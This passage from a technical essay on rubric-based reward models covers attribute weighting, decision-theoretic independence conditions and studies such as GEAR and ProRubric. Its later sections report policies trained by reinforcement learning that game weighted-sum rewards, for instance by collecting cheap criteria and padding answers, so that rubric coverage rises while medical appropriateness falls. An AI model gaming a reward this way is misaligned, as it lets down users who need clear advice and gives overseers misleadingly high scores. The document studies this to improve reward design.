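The researchers then used each set of weights to predict the person's choices in 20 new pairs. The methods gave systematically different weights but predicted about equally well on average, except that equal weights were clearly worse. Equal weights may have done worse here than in Dawes's cases because these weights had to reproduce one person's values, whereas his cases concerned outcomes such as grades. A reward model's task is closer to reproducing a person's values, since its weights are supposed to express what developers or users want.

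### What changes when a policy searches for answers

The condition about negative correlation is the one that training is most likely to break. Take two attributes, X and Y, with the same variance and a correlation of ρ. One author counts Y twice as much as X, and another does the reverse. The correlation between their totals is

$$\mathrm{corr}(X+2Y,\;2X+Y) = \frac{4+5\rho}{5+4\rho}$$

| Correlation between the attributes | Correlation between the two totals |
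|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.93 |
| 0 | 0.80 |
| −0.5 | 0.50 |
| −0.8 | 0.00 |
| −0.9 | −0.36 |

The two authors will mostly agree on which answers are best if good answers tend to be good in every respect, but their rankings may be completely different if the attributes conflict strongly.

Dawes describes a decision that shows where the conflict comes from. In the 1970s, Denver's officials could not agree on how to weigh a police bullet's power to stop an attacker against the harm it might do. Researchers weighted the two equally and found a bullet that everyone accepted. But Dawes adds in a footnote that all but eight of the bullets were inferior overall to another one, so any sensible weights would have selected one of those eight. The weights matter only for the choice among the eight, where more stopping power comes with more risk of harm.

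Early in training, a policy may be able to improve its correctness, coverage and clarity together, and almost any positive weights would reward that. Once the easy improvements are gone, raising one attribute may lower another, and the weights determine which one training favors. In the experiment by Mahmoud and colleagues, completeness rose while correctness fell. Selecting among answers has a similar effect even without training, because if two answers have the same total score, one can score higher on an attribute only by scoring lower on another.

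Unlike students' past grades, a policy's answers change in response to the weights, so a small error in the weights can move the whole set of answers in the wrong direction. Rough weights that predict well on a fixed set of answers may therefore be unsafe to optimize against.

### Nominal and effective weight

An attribute's nominal weight is the weight written in the formula. Its effective weight is its actual influence on which answer wins, which also depends on how much the answers differ on that attribute. In the ibuprofen example, correctness ranged from 4 to 9 and coverage from 4 to 10. Correctness could change the total by at most 0.5 × 5 = 2.5 points and coverage by at most 0.3 × 6 = 1.8, so correctness had more influence, as the author intended.

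Suppose that after some training the policy's answers differ by at most 1 point on correctness and 8 on coverage.

| Attribute | Nominal weight | Largest difference between answers | Largest contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Coverage | 0.3 | 8 | 2.4 |

Coverage now decides which answer scores higher. An answer that gains 8 points of coverage and loses 1 point of correctness ends up 1.9 points ahead. GRPO doesn't correct this, because it rescales the total without changing each attribute's share of it.

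This can be the right result. If the author chose the weights by considering real trade-offs and the point was lost for a minor imprecision, the fuller answer should win. But the wrong answer wins if the point was lost for leaving out the warning that the combination of drugs is risky, and the judge simply uses a narrow part of its scale for correctness. The weights and ranges look the same in both cases, so someone has to read the answers to know which case it is.

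Rescaling each attribute within every group of answers would not be a safe remedy either, because the 1-point difference in correctness would then count as much as a 10-point difference, even if the smaller difference came from the judge's random error. The same mistake made a $200 saving decisive in the choice of car.

### How the judge's confidence changes the weights

Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, found a related problem in rubric rewards. Their judge answers "Yes" or "No" to each criterion, and the score D is the log probability of "Yes" minus the log probability of "No", so a confident "Yes" earns more than a hesitant one.

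For each criterion k, the gap Δ_k is the average score of answers that meet the criterion minus the average score of answers that don't. Meeting a criterion with weight w_k raises the expected reward by its effective weight, w_kΔ_k, ignoring normalization. On the PointRubric dataset, with a Mistral-7B judge, the gaps averaged 22 with a standard deviation of about 9, so criteria with equal nominal weights could differ greatly in influence.

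When the judge gives verdicts of 1 or 0, the gap is the share of satisfactory answers it accepts minus the share of unsatisfactory answers it accepts. Suppose it accepts 90% of the answers that meet an essential criterion and 50% of those that don't, but 95% and 5% for an important criterion. Gunjal and colleagues give essential criteria a weight of 1.0 and important ones 0.7, so the effective weights are 1.0 × 0.4 = 0.40 and 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63. The important criterion has more influence than the essential one because the judge recognizes it more reliably.

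To see how the gaps affect rankings, Fan and colleagues write the score of answer i on criterion k as

$$D_{ik} = a_k + \Delta_k Y_{ik} + \varepsilon_{ik}$$

where a_k is the average score of answers that fail the criterion, Y_ik is 1 if answer i meets it and 0 otherwise, and ε_ik is the remaining error. With K equally weighted criteria, subtracting the reward of answer j from that of answer i removes a_k. Splitting each gap into the average gap, Δ̄, and its departure from the average then gives

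$$R_i-R_j=\underbrace{\frac{\bar\Delta\,(S_i-S_j)}{K}}_{B}+\underbrace{\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k}(\Delta_k-\bar\Delta)(Y_{ik}-Y_{jk})}_{G}+\underbrace{\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k}(\varepsilon_{ik}-\varepsilon_{jk})}_{E}$$

where S is the number of criteria an answer meets. B rewards the answer that meets more criteria. G favours the answer that meets the criteria with larger gaps, and E is the effect of errors in the individual scores.

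Suppose a rubric on ibuprofen has three criteria: a warning about blood pressure, a warning about the kidneys, and advice to ask a pharmacist. Their gaps are 4, 4 and 16, averaging 8. One answer gives both warnings, and another gives only the advice to ask a pharmacist. Then B = 8/3 in favour of the first answer, but G = −16/3. The second answer therefore wins, although it meets fewer criteria and every individual score is correct.

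Mistral-7B's scores showed this effect on PointRubric. The judge ranked 99.0% of pairs correctly when G favoured the better answer, but 86.4% when G favoured the worse one.

### Equalizing the gaps made rankings worse

The obvious fix is to divide each criterion's scores by its gap. Fan and colleagues did this using the true labels, which a developer would not normally have. They then measured how often the rewards ranked a whole group of answers in the correct order, counting ties as errors.

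| Judge and dataset | Original scores | Equalized gaps | Yes-or-no verdicts | Clipped scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, PointRubric | 75.30% | 70.26% | 31.41% | 77.22% |
| Mistral-7B, RubricHub-6 | 14.87% | 12.39% | 2.30% | 16.11% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, PointRubric | 84.89% | 79.14% | 62.83% | 85.37% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, RubricHub-6 | 36.99% | 21.95% | 17.17% | 42.12% |

Equalizing the gaps removes G but also changes E, because it divides the errors by the gaps. If two criteria have gaps of 4 and 16 and the same typical error of 2 points, the errors become 0.5 and 0.125. The criterion with the smaller gap, on which the judge was less certain, now contributes more noise. Without equalizing, that criterion would have less influence, which can be useful because a small gap is partly a sign of an unreliable score.

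The researchers' own method, dual-center clipping, limits extreme scores and leaves the others unchanged. For each prompt, it divides all the answers' scores on all the criteria into a low and a high cluster and finds the median of each. It then raises any score below the lower median to that median and reduces any score above the upper median to that one. In the example with gaps of 4, 4 and 16, suppose the medians are 6 points apart and the scores behind the two small gaps lie between them. The large gap shrinks to 6, and the answer that meets two criteria wins by (4 + 4 − 6)/3, or about 0.67.

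The improvement on fixed answers was modest, and replacing the weaker judge with the stronger one helped much more. Clipping only the high scores put 1,004 of the 1,964 groups in the correct order, almost as many as the 1,007 from clipping both ends. Clipping made a larger difference in training. Fan and colleagues trained a small policy with GRPO on writing tasks, each with 31 or 32 criteria. The policy's result on the WritingBench benchmark rose from 43.3 to 45.8 when trained on the original scores and to 52.2 when trained on clipped ones. However, WritingBench also scores answers against criteria, so the result doesn't show whether readers without a rubric would prefer the new answers.

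Clipping also makes the reward harder to check. The limits depend on the other answers in the group, so an auditor can't recompute one answer's reward from that answer alone.

### Learning the weights from preferences

A developer can infer weights from comparisons of whole answers instead of asking anyone for them. Some designs fit one fixed set of weights, for instance with logistic regression. Dawes describes an older form of this approach, called bootstrapping, in which a researcher fits a weighted sum to an expert's overall judgments and then uses the sum in place of the expert. The sum usually predicted outcomes better than the expert because it applied the same weights every time. But random weights often did as well, so much of the benefit came from consistency rather than the expert's weights.

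Learned weights can correct for unequal ranges and gaps because they are fitted using the scores the judge actually gives. Fan and colleagues tested this on PointRubric, whose official weights are 3 for "hard" criteria and 1 for "soft" ones. They used these weights to define the correct order of the answers, then ranked the answers by combining each of two judges' scores in five ways. Compared with equal weights, the official weights still lowered accuracy in four of the ten cases and made no difference in two. Weights from a small trained network raised accuracy in nine cases, by 0.4 to 5.2 points. The network needed labelled rankings for training, and the researchers warn that learned weights are prone to overfitting.

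The correction makes the weights harder to interpret. Suppose two attributes matter equally, but one attribute's scores vary by 2 points and the other's by 8. Fitted weights of 0.8 and 0.2 would give them the same influence, since 0.8 × 2 = 0.2 × 8. A reader who read the weights as importance would think the first attribute mattered four times as much. When attributes are closely correlated, as correctness and helpfulness are in HelpSteer2, the division of weight between them could also be largely accidental.

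### Weights that change with the prompt

A fixed list applies the same exchange rates to every request, although accuracy may matter more in a question about medicines and style more in a request for a poem. ArmoRM's second network, known as a gating network, adjusts the weights accordingly, and the reward is

$$r(x,y)=\sum_{j=1}^{19} g_j(x)\,s_j(x,y)$$

where s_j is the score on attribute j and g_j is the weight that the gating network gives it. The weights depend on the prompt x but not on the answer y. All answers to one prompt therefore face the same weights, and a policy can't change them by rewording its answer. Fan and colleagues' network lacks this protection, because it computes the weights from the scores of the whole group of answers.

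For any prompt, an auditor can list ArmoRM's 19 weights and 19 scores and see how they produce the total. This can reveal, for example, that coverage outweighed correctness on a medical question. But the weights change with the prompt, so there is no single list to approve before training, and the gating network outputs them without an explanation. The auditor would have to examine many prompts to find out when safety or correctness receives little weight, and a sample could miss the kind of prompt where that low weight matters.

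## When attribute scores may be added: the independence conditions

The usual rubric formula is a weighted sum. Even with suitable weights, it assumes that an extra point on one attribute is worth the same whatever the other scores are, so that three more points of coverage improve a wrong answer as much as a correct one. Decision analysts call assumptions of this kind independence conditions. Fishburn (1965), in *Independence in Utility Theory with Whole Product Sets*, observed that most procedures for rating people and products rely on them, often implicitly.

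### Ranking finished answers

The weakest of the conditions, preferential independence, concerns trade-offs. Correctness and coverage are preferentially independent of clarity if a person's choice between two combinations of them never depends on how clear the answers are. In symbols,

$$(x_1,x_2,z)\succsim(x_1',x_2',z)\;\Rightarrow\;(x_1,x_2,z')\succsim(x_1',x_2',z')$$

where x₁ and x₂ are levels of correctness and coverage, z and z′ are any two levels of clarity, and ≿ means "is at least as good as". To test the condition, an analyst fixes clarity at 3 and asks whether the person prefers an answer with 9 for correctness and 4 for coverage or one with 8 for both. The analyst then repeats the question with clarity at 9. If the preference changes, the condition fails.

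Suppose at least three attributes matter, every pair passes this test, and the person's preferences are consistent. Then, given some technical conditions, there are functions v_i for which the sum

$$v(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{n} v_i(x_i)$$

ranks all possible answers correctly. Fischer (1972), in *Four Methods for Assessing Multi-Attribute Utilities*, sets out this result, along with a related condition, cancellation, for cases with only two attributes. The person must have preferences over every combination of levels, even ones that no real option has. Abdellaoui and Gonzales (2013), in *Multiattribute Utility Theory*, call this a price to pay for being able to decompose the function. For a reward model the requirement is reasonable, since a policy may later produce combinations that nobody had seen.

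Some preferences fail even this test. Fein and colleagues, for example, hold that hedging improves a wrong answer but makes a correct one worse.

Other preferences can look non-additive and still pass. Suppose an answer's value is its correctness multiplied by its coverage, with both above zero. Coverage is then worth more in a correct answer, but the logarithm of the value is a sum:

$$\log(x_1x_2)=\log x_1+\log x_2$$

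Taking logarithms doesn't change the order of the answers, so best-of-n sampling would make the same choice with either formula.

### Training compares gambles

Reinforcement learning depends on more than the order. Apart from the KL penalty, it maximizes the expected reward

$$\mathbb{E}[r]=\sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\,r(x,y)$$

where π(y | x) is the probability that the policy gives answer y to prompt x. This is the formula for the expected utility of a gamble, with answers as the prizes. The reward therefore has to get the distances between answers right as well as their order.

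The product of the attribute scores and the sum of their logarithms rank single answers identically, but as rewards they can favour different policies. Suppose one policy always scores 5 for both correctness and coverage, while another scores 10 for both half the time and 1 for both otherwise. If the reward is the product, the steady policy averages 25 and the erratic one 50.5. If the reward is the sum of the logarithms, the steady policy averages 3.2 and the erratic one 2.3.

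*Multi-Attribute Utility Theory* (v. Winterfeldt and Fischer, 1973) warns that an additive function that works for sure outcomes may not work for risky ones. Checking that a rubric ranks sample answers correctly tests it for best-of-n sampling, but only partly for training.

### Utility independence and the multiplicative form

Utility independence extends the idea to gambles. Correctness is utility independent of the other attributes if a person's preferences among gambles on correctness alone stay the same wherever the others are fixed. An equivalent statement is that

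$$u(x_1,z)=a(z)+b(z)\,u_1(x_1),\qquad b(z)>0$$

where u is the utility of the whole answer, u₁ is a utility function for correctness, and z now stands for all the other attributes. They may shift or stretch the utility of correctness but not otherwise change it. The analyst fixes coverage at 2 and asks which certain level of correctness would be as good as an even chance of 3 or 9. The person should name the same level when coverage is fixed at 9.

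Keeney (1975), in *Multiattribute Utility Analysis*, gives the main theorem. With three or more attributes, it is enough that one of them is utility independent of the rest and that each pair containing it is preferentially independent of the rest. The utility function must then be either additive,

$$u(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{n} k_i u_i(x_i)$$

or multiplicative,

$$1+k\,u(x)=\prod_{i=1}^{n}\big(1+k\,k_i\,u_i(x_i)\big)$$

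All the utilities run from 0 to 1. The constant k_i is the utility of an answer that is at its best on attribute i and at its worst on everything else, and k follows from setting every utility to 1:

$$1+k=\prod_{i=1}^{n}(1+k\,k_i)$$

If the k_i add up to 1, the additive form holds. If they add up to less than 1, k is positive and the attributes reinforce one another. If they add up to more than 1, k is negative and each attribute partly replaces the others. With two attributes, the theorem requires each to be utility independent of the other.

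Suppose correctness and coverage are the only attributes, a correct answer with the worst coverage has a utility of 0.6, and a wrong answer with the best coverage has a utility of 0.1. These utilities add up to 0.7, and k is 5, since (1 + 5 × 0.6)(1 + 5 × 0.1) = 1 + 5. Moving from the worst coverage to the best then adds 0.4 to the utility of a correct answer but only 0.1 to that of a wrong one.

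The theorem is practical because it needs only as many assumptions as there are attributes. Keeney (1974) points out in *Multiplicative Utility Functions* that each assumption involves either a trade-off between two attributes or gambles on one, using a six-attribute problem about Mexico City's airport as an example. The multilinear form, which is more general, has a separate coefficient for every subset of the attributes. Yntema and Klem used one with eight coefficients to model how 20 US Air Force pilots judged the safety of a landing from cloud ceiling, visibility and remaining fuel. A rubric with 20 criteria would need more than a million coefficients.

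### The test for an additive reward

Training on a weighted sum of attribute scores requires additive independence, the strongest of the conditions. It holds if a person's preferences among gambles depend only on the probabilities of each attribute's levels, not on which levels occur together. Fishburn proved that, for someone who maximizes expected utility over a finite set of outcomes, the utility function is additive if and only if this condition holds.

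To test this condition, the analyst offers two gambles in which each prize has the same probability but the prizes are paired differently. In Fischer's example, one gamble gives an even chance of $5,000 with a new Volvo or $10 with a rusty hubcap. The other gives an even chance of $5,000 with the hubcap or $10 with the Volvo. A person's utilities for the money and the other prize can be added only if that person is indifferent between the gambles. In what Fischer calls a casual survey, most people preferred the second, which guarantees something valuable.

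The same test works on policies that answer the question about ibuprofen and blood-pressure tablets. Suppose clarity is constant, correctness and coverage each score 2 or 8, and their weights are 0.5 and 0.3 as before. The last column gives a plausible rating of how useful each answer is to the patient, from 0 to 100.

| Answer | Correctness | Coverage | Weighted sum | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
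| Right and full | 8 | 8 | 6.4 | 100 |
| Right and thin | 8 | 2 | 4.6 | 80 |
| Wrong and thin | 2 | 2 | 1.6 | 10 |
| Wrong and full | 2 | 8 | 3.4 | 0 |

Two policies are each right half the time. The first gives detailed answers when it is right and thin ones when it is wrong, and the second does the reverse. Both average 4.0 on the weighted sum, but the first averages 55 for usefulness and the second averages 40.

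Changing the weights would not help, because for any weights

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_j w_j s_j\Big]=\sum_j w_j\,\mathbb{E}[s_j]$$

where s_j is the score on attribute j. The expected reward depends only on the policy's average score for each attribute, and both policies average 5 for correctness and 5 for coverage. A developer who monitored these averages during training would see no difference either.

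In the table, detail makes a wrong answer worse, because a patient may find a well-supported mistake more convincing. The multiplicative form can't represent this because its score always rises with coverage, so its conditions aren't met here either.

Analysts can also check for additivity when they elicit the constants k_i. For each attribute i, they ask a person to compare a sure option that is best on that attribute and worst on all the others with a gamble that gives the best possible outcome with probability p and the worst otherwise. The p at which the person is indifferent is k_i, and these probabilities should sum to 1 if the utility is additive. When Fischer put such questions to students who were evaluating cars, the probabilities usually didn't sum to 1, and Fischer rescaled them. Rescaling hides any interaction between the attributes, although the sums may have been off only because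 the students found the questions hard.

### Independent preferences and uncorrelated scores

Preferential, utility and additive independence concern what a person wants. They are different from statistical independence, which concerns how often attribute levels occur together in a set of answers. You can use a table of correlations to find redundant attributes, but not to determine whether attribute values can be added.

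Highly correlated attributes may each deserve credit, such as naming the right drug and giving the right dose. Coverage could be worthless in wrong answers even if it were uncorrelated with correctness, with every level of one appearing equally often with every level of the other.

Correlation between attributes affects how much a failed condition matters in practice. If thorough answers are nearly always correct, a formula that overrates thorough but wrong answers will rarely cause a mistake. Training can remove this protection by making thorough but wrong answers more common.

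### How close an additive formula can come

In 1961, Yntema and Torgerson argued that a sum should approximate the true value very well whenever more of each attribute is always better. In their numerical example, which multiplied attributes in pairs, the sum accounted for 94% of the variance. Fischer tested the claim on 1,000 random options with three, six or nine uncorrelated attributes, each between 1 and 100. When the true value was the sum of the attributes plus the products of all pairs, the best additive formula correlated with it at 0.964 for three attributes and 0.990 for nine. When the true value was the sum plus a single product of all the attributes, the correlation was only 0.678 for six attributes and 0.480 for nine.

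A short calculation shows why. If n independent attributes are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the best additive formula explains this share of the variance in their product:

$$\frac{n/3}{(4/3)^n-1}$$

The share is 86% for two attributes, 43% for six and 24% for nine. When many attributes are multiplied together, one very low score makes the whole product low. Medical advice may work this way if a single dangerous error cancels the benefit of everything else. Many rubrics have more than nine criteria, although few would need all of them to interact.

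Fischer also tested sums of curved functions, for attributes whose early points are worth more than later ones. Treating each point as equally valuable gave correlations of about 0.97 for a gentle curve, but only about 0.7 for one that levelled off quickly. A rubric author can account for the curve by assigning values to a few intermediate levels, and still add the attribute scores.

People's stated preferences were more additive than Fischer expected. Ten students rated 27 hypothetical jobs that differed in salary, city and type of work. For each job, they also said how likely they would have to be to get the best job before they would give up the one described and risk ending up with the worst. A sum of separate effects for the three attributes accounted for 99.2% of the systematic variation in the ratings and 98.8% in the risky judgments.

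The jobs were hypothetical and the sample was small. Thoroughness also can't make up for dangerous advice the way salary can make up for a dull city. Fischer still recommended testing for additivity before adding utilities under risk, because a sum can badly misrepresent preferences that interact.

### Extra weight for the worst attribute

Birnbaum (2021), in *Multiattribute judgment*, found clear interactions in an experiment on vaccines. In late 2020, before US regulators had authorized any COVID-19 vaccine, 104 students judged how likely they would be to accept hypothetical ones. The 119 descriptions gave the price, the risk of side effects, and the effectiveness, alone or in combination.

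If the attributes added up, improving one of them would raise the rating by the same amount whatever the others were. Instead, a bad level on one attribute reduced the effect of the others. Birnbaum fitted the ratings with

$$R=\frac{\sum_i w_i s_i}{\sum_i w_i}+\omega\,(s_{\max}-s_{\min})$$

where s_i is the subjective value of attribute i and s_max and s_min are the highest and lowest of those values. The sums also include a starting impression. The constant ω was −0.21, which moves weight from the best attribute to the worst. Effectiveness had a weight of 0.17 when it was a vaccine's best attribute and 0.59 when it was the worst. With the fitted values, going from the lowest to the highest effectiveness raises the rating of a cheap vaccine by 4.4 points if its risk is low, but by 3.0 if its risk is high.

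Of the 104 students, 83 had a negative ω, so the pattern was not just a product of averaging different people. Uneven use of the rating scale could not explain the result either. If impressions were additive, the difference in likeableness between "loyal and understanding" and "loyal and obnoxious" would equal the difference between "malicious and understanding" and "malicious and obnoxious". In 1974, Birnbaum had asked people to compare these differences directly, and they judged the first to be about twice the second.

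The interaction also depends on the purpose of the judgment. Birnbaum describes studies of used cars in which people gave more weight to low estimates of a car's value when setting a buyer's highest price, and to high estimates when setting a seller's lowest price. An annotator deciding whether to rely on an answer is in a position like the buyer's and may give extra weight to the answer's worst fault. A Bradley–Terry model could learn this from comparisons of whole answers, but a fixed weighted sum cannot represent it.

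These experiments describe how people judge but don't establish how they should, so a rubric author might reasonably decide that the students gave too little credit for a vaccine's good points.

### Redefining the attributes

Practitioners respond to such failures by changing the attributes until adding them makes sense. In Fischer's example, the number of left shoes and the number of right shoes don't have additive values, because a left shoe is of little use without a right one. But the value of the number of pairs may well be one that can be added to the value of the rest of a wardrobe. Ward Edwards, a founder of the field, argued that it was hard to imagine a choice between certain outcomes for which additivity would fail, and Fischer agrees if the attributes are well chosen.

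In the ibuprofen example, the author could replace coverage with "coverage of sound advice". If answer C, which was exhaustive but wrong on the central point, then scored 4 instead of 10 on this attribute, its total would fall from 7.0 to 5.2, well below the other two answers.

Redefining coverage to count only correct points keeps the formula simple but makes judging harder. The judge must now check whether each point is correct to score coverage, so a mistake about correctness can affect two scores. An auditor can read the new definition but can't tell from the coverage score whether an answer left things out or got them wrong. Whoever writes the definition also has to notice the interaction between correctness and coverage in advance.

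Keeney suggests using different functions for different ranges of the attributes. A rubric could have one formula for answers that are correct on the central point and another for those that aren't. Keeney adds that an additive or multiplicative function may be a good approximation even when its conditions don't hold exactly.

### Writing prerequisites into the reward

*Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (Lv, Chen and colleagues, 2026) keeps the criteria separate and represents their interactions in a graph. The paper uses "false credit propagation" to mean that a criterion adds a reward or penalty even though the condition that makes it relevant is absent. This can happen even if the judge scores every criterion correctly, because the error arises when the formula adds the scores.

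Before training, the GEAR method gives a language model the prompt and the rubric, but no answers, and has it draw links from "parent" criteria to the "child" criteria that depend on them. Each of the three kinds of link has a retention factor λ, the share of the child's credit that remains if the parent is not met.

| Link | λ | Parent | Child |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak prerequisite | 0.6 | Suggests a likely muscle strain | Adds that warm compresses may help |
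| Strong prerequisite | 0.2 | Explains that a potassium level is normal | Concludes that low potassium is an unlikely cause |
| Activation | 0 | Mentions that the patient is pregnant | Wrongly recommends a drug that is unsafe in pregnancy |

The program then removes invalid links and breaks any loops. During training, the judge gives each criterion i a score p_i between 0 and 1, which GEAR treats as the probability that the answer meets it. Working from parents to children, GEAR computes an adjusted probability

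$$\hat q_i=p_i\prod_{j\in \mathrm{Pa}(i)}\big(\hat q_j+(1-\hat q_j)\lambda_{ji}\big)$$

where Pa(i) is the set of parents of criterion i. A criterion without parents keeps its original score. The reward is the usual weighted sum with q̂_i in place of p_i, divided by the total of the positive weights.

Suppose the child attribute "explains how the drugs interact" has a score of 0.9 and depends strongly on its parent, "tells the user to check with a doctor or pharmacist". The child's score falls to 0.9 × (0.95 + 0.05 × 0.2) = 0.86 if the parent's score is 0.95, and to 0.9 × (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2) = 0.25 if the parent's score is 0.1.

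With one parent, the formula is the same as

$$\hat q_i=\lambda\,p_i+(1-\lambda)\,p_i\,\hat q_j$$

so part of the credit is additive and the rest depends on meeting both criteria. This lets the reward tell apart the policies in the lottery test. Suppose correctness and coverage are criteria with equal weights, and coverage depends strongly on correctness. The policy that elaborates only when it is right then averages 0.5, and the one that elaborates only when it is wrong averages 0.3.

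However, a wrong answer still gets 0.1 more if it is detailed, because links can shrink a criterion's contribution but cannot make it negative. If detail makes a wrong answer harmful, the rubric needs a separate penalty for detail in wrong answers.

Lv and colleagues trained two small policies with GRPO on medical, writing and legal tasks, changing only how the reward combined the scores. They used one judge for training and a larger one for the final evaluation. The table gives averages over the three benchmarks. "Hard gating" gives a child criterion no credit if the judge marks its parent as unmet. "Conditions in the wording" adds the prerequisites to the text of each criterion and then uses a weighted sum, which directly tests redefining the attributes.

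| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 66.4 | 66.6 |
| Hard gating | 64.0 | 64.1 |
| Conditions in the wording | 69.9 | 70.4 |
| GEAR | 72.6 | 73.9 |

Redefinition achieved about half of GEAR's improvement. Hard gating did worse than ignoring the links, probably because one mistaken verdict on a parent removed credit the answer deserved. Performance also depended on whether the links were correct. With the Qwen policy, the average fell to 65.6 when the links were randomly rearranged and rose to 70.0 when they were correct but all had the same retention factor.

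When the judge accepted a child but not its parent, GEAR removed 96.5% of the credit or penalty that the weighted sum would have counted. This result is nearly guaranteed, since the measure uses the same scores and links as the reward. GEAR also removed much deserved credit. When the judge accepted both parent and child, the child kept 27% of its score on average. In a set of 300 cases that people had labelled, it kept 65%, compared with 23% under hard gating.

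These benchmarks, too, score answers against written criteria. In a blind comparison of 250 pairs of answers, people preferred GEAR's in 72.9% of the pairs that weren't ties. But they judged how well the answers fitted the rubric and did not check the facts as medical or legal experts would.

The graph gives an auditor more to check. The medical rubrics averaged 11.5 criteria and 10.9 links, and a wrong link can lower a good answer's score. Two annotators examined 180 links and judged 91.7% of them valid, but nobody measured how many links were missing.

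## How policies exploit weighted sums, and other ways to combine scores

A weighted sum lets an answer make up for a serious fault with enough small merits. Someone choosing between finished answers might accept this compensation as fair. In training, it also affects what the policy learns, because some merits are much easier to acquire than others.

### Why the cheapest criteria come first

Suppose a policy meets criterion i with probability p_i. Its expected reward under the usual rubric formula is

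$$\mathbb{E}[r]=\frac{\sum_i w_i\,p_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

When criteria have equal weights, raising p_i by ten percentage points adds the same reward whether the criterion requires clinical reasoning or one stock sentence. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) compares a correct decision about how urgently a patient needs care with a reminder to stay hydrated. A small model often gets the decision wrong but can add the reminder to any answer, so adding the reminder is the easier way to raise the score.

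The incentive changes if criteria are grouped and a group earns its weight W_k only when all its criteria hold. If the policy meets the criteria independently of one another, the gain from improving criterion i in group k is

$$\frac{\partial\,\mathbb{E}[r]}{\partial p_i}=\frac{W_k}{\sum_\ell W_\ell}\prod_{j\in k,\;j\neq i}p_j$$

For example, a group of three criteria on ibuprofen might be a warning about blood pressure, a warning about the kidneys, and advice to ask a pharmacist. Suppose the policy gives each warning 90% of the time and the advice 20% of the time. Raising the advice to 30% makes the policy 8.1 percentage points more likely to meet all three criteria, while raising one warning to 100% adds only 1.8 points. A sum with equal weights would reward both improvements by the same amount.

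The formulas show what the reward pays for, but not how quickly a policy will learn it.

### Higher coverage, worse medical advice

The same paper tested the argument by training Qwen3-4B, a policy with 4 billion parameters, on medical questions with roughly 30 criteria each. Training ran for 300 steps of GRPO with a weighted sum as the reward. The researchers then scored the policy out of 100 on coverage and appropriateness. Coverage is the score on HealthBench's question-specific criteria, which are the same kind as the training rubrics. Appropriateness is the score on criteria that practising physicians wrote and the researchers kept out of training, such as whether the answer states an emergency referral clearly.

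Coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1, while appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. In repeat runs, more than half of the fall came in the first 50 steps. When a user wrote only "My baby has a fever", the trained policy replied with 10,890 characters and failed both physicians' criteria for that case. One criterion was that a referral should not be so wordy that it distracts the user from seeking care.

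A language model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, scored both measures, so the fall could in principle reflect that model's biases. But its verdicts matched physicians' verdicts almost as well as the average physician's did (0.62 against 0.65, where 1 is perfect agreement). Two judges from different companies also compared the answers without a rubric. Excluding ties and inconsistent verdicts, one preferred the untrained model's answers in 66% of pairs and the other in 94%.

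### Changing only how the scores combine

The researchers then kept the criteria and changed how the reward combined them. In one variant, a language model sorted the criteria into two to five groups, and the judge credited a group only if all its criteria were met. In another, which used implicit aggregation, the judge read the whole list and gave one rating from 1 to 10.

The paper's own method, ProRubric, also uses groups, but it rewrites each one as a short description of what a good answer achieves. Each description ends with a failure clause, a condition such as delaying urgent care that voids the group whatever else the answer contains.

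| Reward used in training | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum, shorter answers | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Weighted sum, revised weights | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Same criteria in groups that must hold together | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Same criteria, one holistic score | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| ProRubric with partial credit | 36.3 | 35.1 |
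| ProRubric with a single group | 36.9 | 33.5 |

Grouping the criteria without rewording them recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness, and a single holistic score recovered nearly 40%. Revising the weights to triple those of critical criteria, remove points for formatting and penalize needless tests didn't help. Partial credit worked as well as all-or-nothing credit, so strictness doesn't explain the improvement. In all the successful variants, no single criterion earns reward by itself.

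Combining the scores differently is only part of the remedy. When the researchers added a criterion that the answer should address the question, stay in scope and suit the user, the weighted sum's appropriateness rose to 34.2, nearly as high as with grouping. They set this result apart because the new criterion measures almost the same thing as the physicians' criteria. Still, it suggests that Mahmoud and colleagues were partly right to blame incomplete rubrics. With the extra criterion, ProRubric reached 43.1 and the holistic score 44.1.

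The difference in length is also only limited evidence, because the shorter answers, though 42% shorter than those from ordinary training, were still 6,800 characters long, more than twice the length of the untrained model's. A strong KL penalty shortened the answers from weighted-sum training to 4,100 characters and raised their appropriateness to 49.3, but coverage rose only to 28.4. With a weaker penalty, ProRubric reached a coverage of 30.5 and kept appropriateness at 48.0.

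### Where regrouping falls short

All of these policies ended up less appropriate than the untrained model. The only trained model that improved was trained by imitation instead of reinforcement learning. The researchers fine-tuned it on published answers, each the best of six by rubric score, and its appropriateness rose to 66.3. They conclude that the rubric data does harm only when it is used as an additive reward. Another possible explanation is that picking the best of six finished answers optimizes the rubric score much less than hundreds of steps of reinforcement learning do.

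ProRubric still sums its group scores, so a policy can make up for a low score in one group with high scores in others. Its rubric for a user with neck and abdominal pain after a car accident has 32 criteria in four groups: recognizing the emergency (weight 59), possible causes (118), expected tests (36) and clear communication (20). An answer that fails to send the user to urgent care loses the 59 points for recognizing the emergency but can still earn the other 174 of 233, or 75%. Answers from the model trained with ProRubric averaged 9,800 characters, compared with 3,000 for the untrained model.

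The results also varied by subject. The researchers trained a separate policy for each subject and scored its answers for appropriateness on four general criteria, such as answering the main request first and leaving out unhelpful material. The table shows how these scores changed.

| Subject | Weighted sum | ProRubric |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | −28.9 | −15.6 |
| Science | −11.2 | −3.7 |
| Dialogue | −7.1 | −0.3 |
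| Writing | +16.0 | +24.3 |

In science, regrouping the original criteria or scoring them holistically recovered at most 3.2 points, compared with 7.5 for ProRubric's rewritten descriptions. Science criteria often require a derivation, so a policy often can't satisfy them just by mentioning a term. The science policy still earned reward for adding correct but unrequested material.

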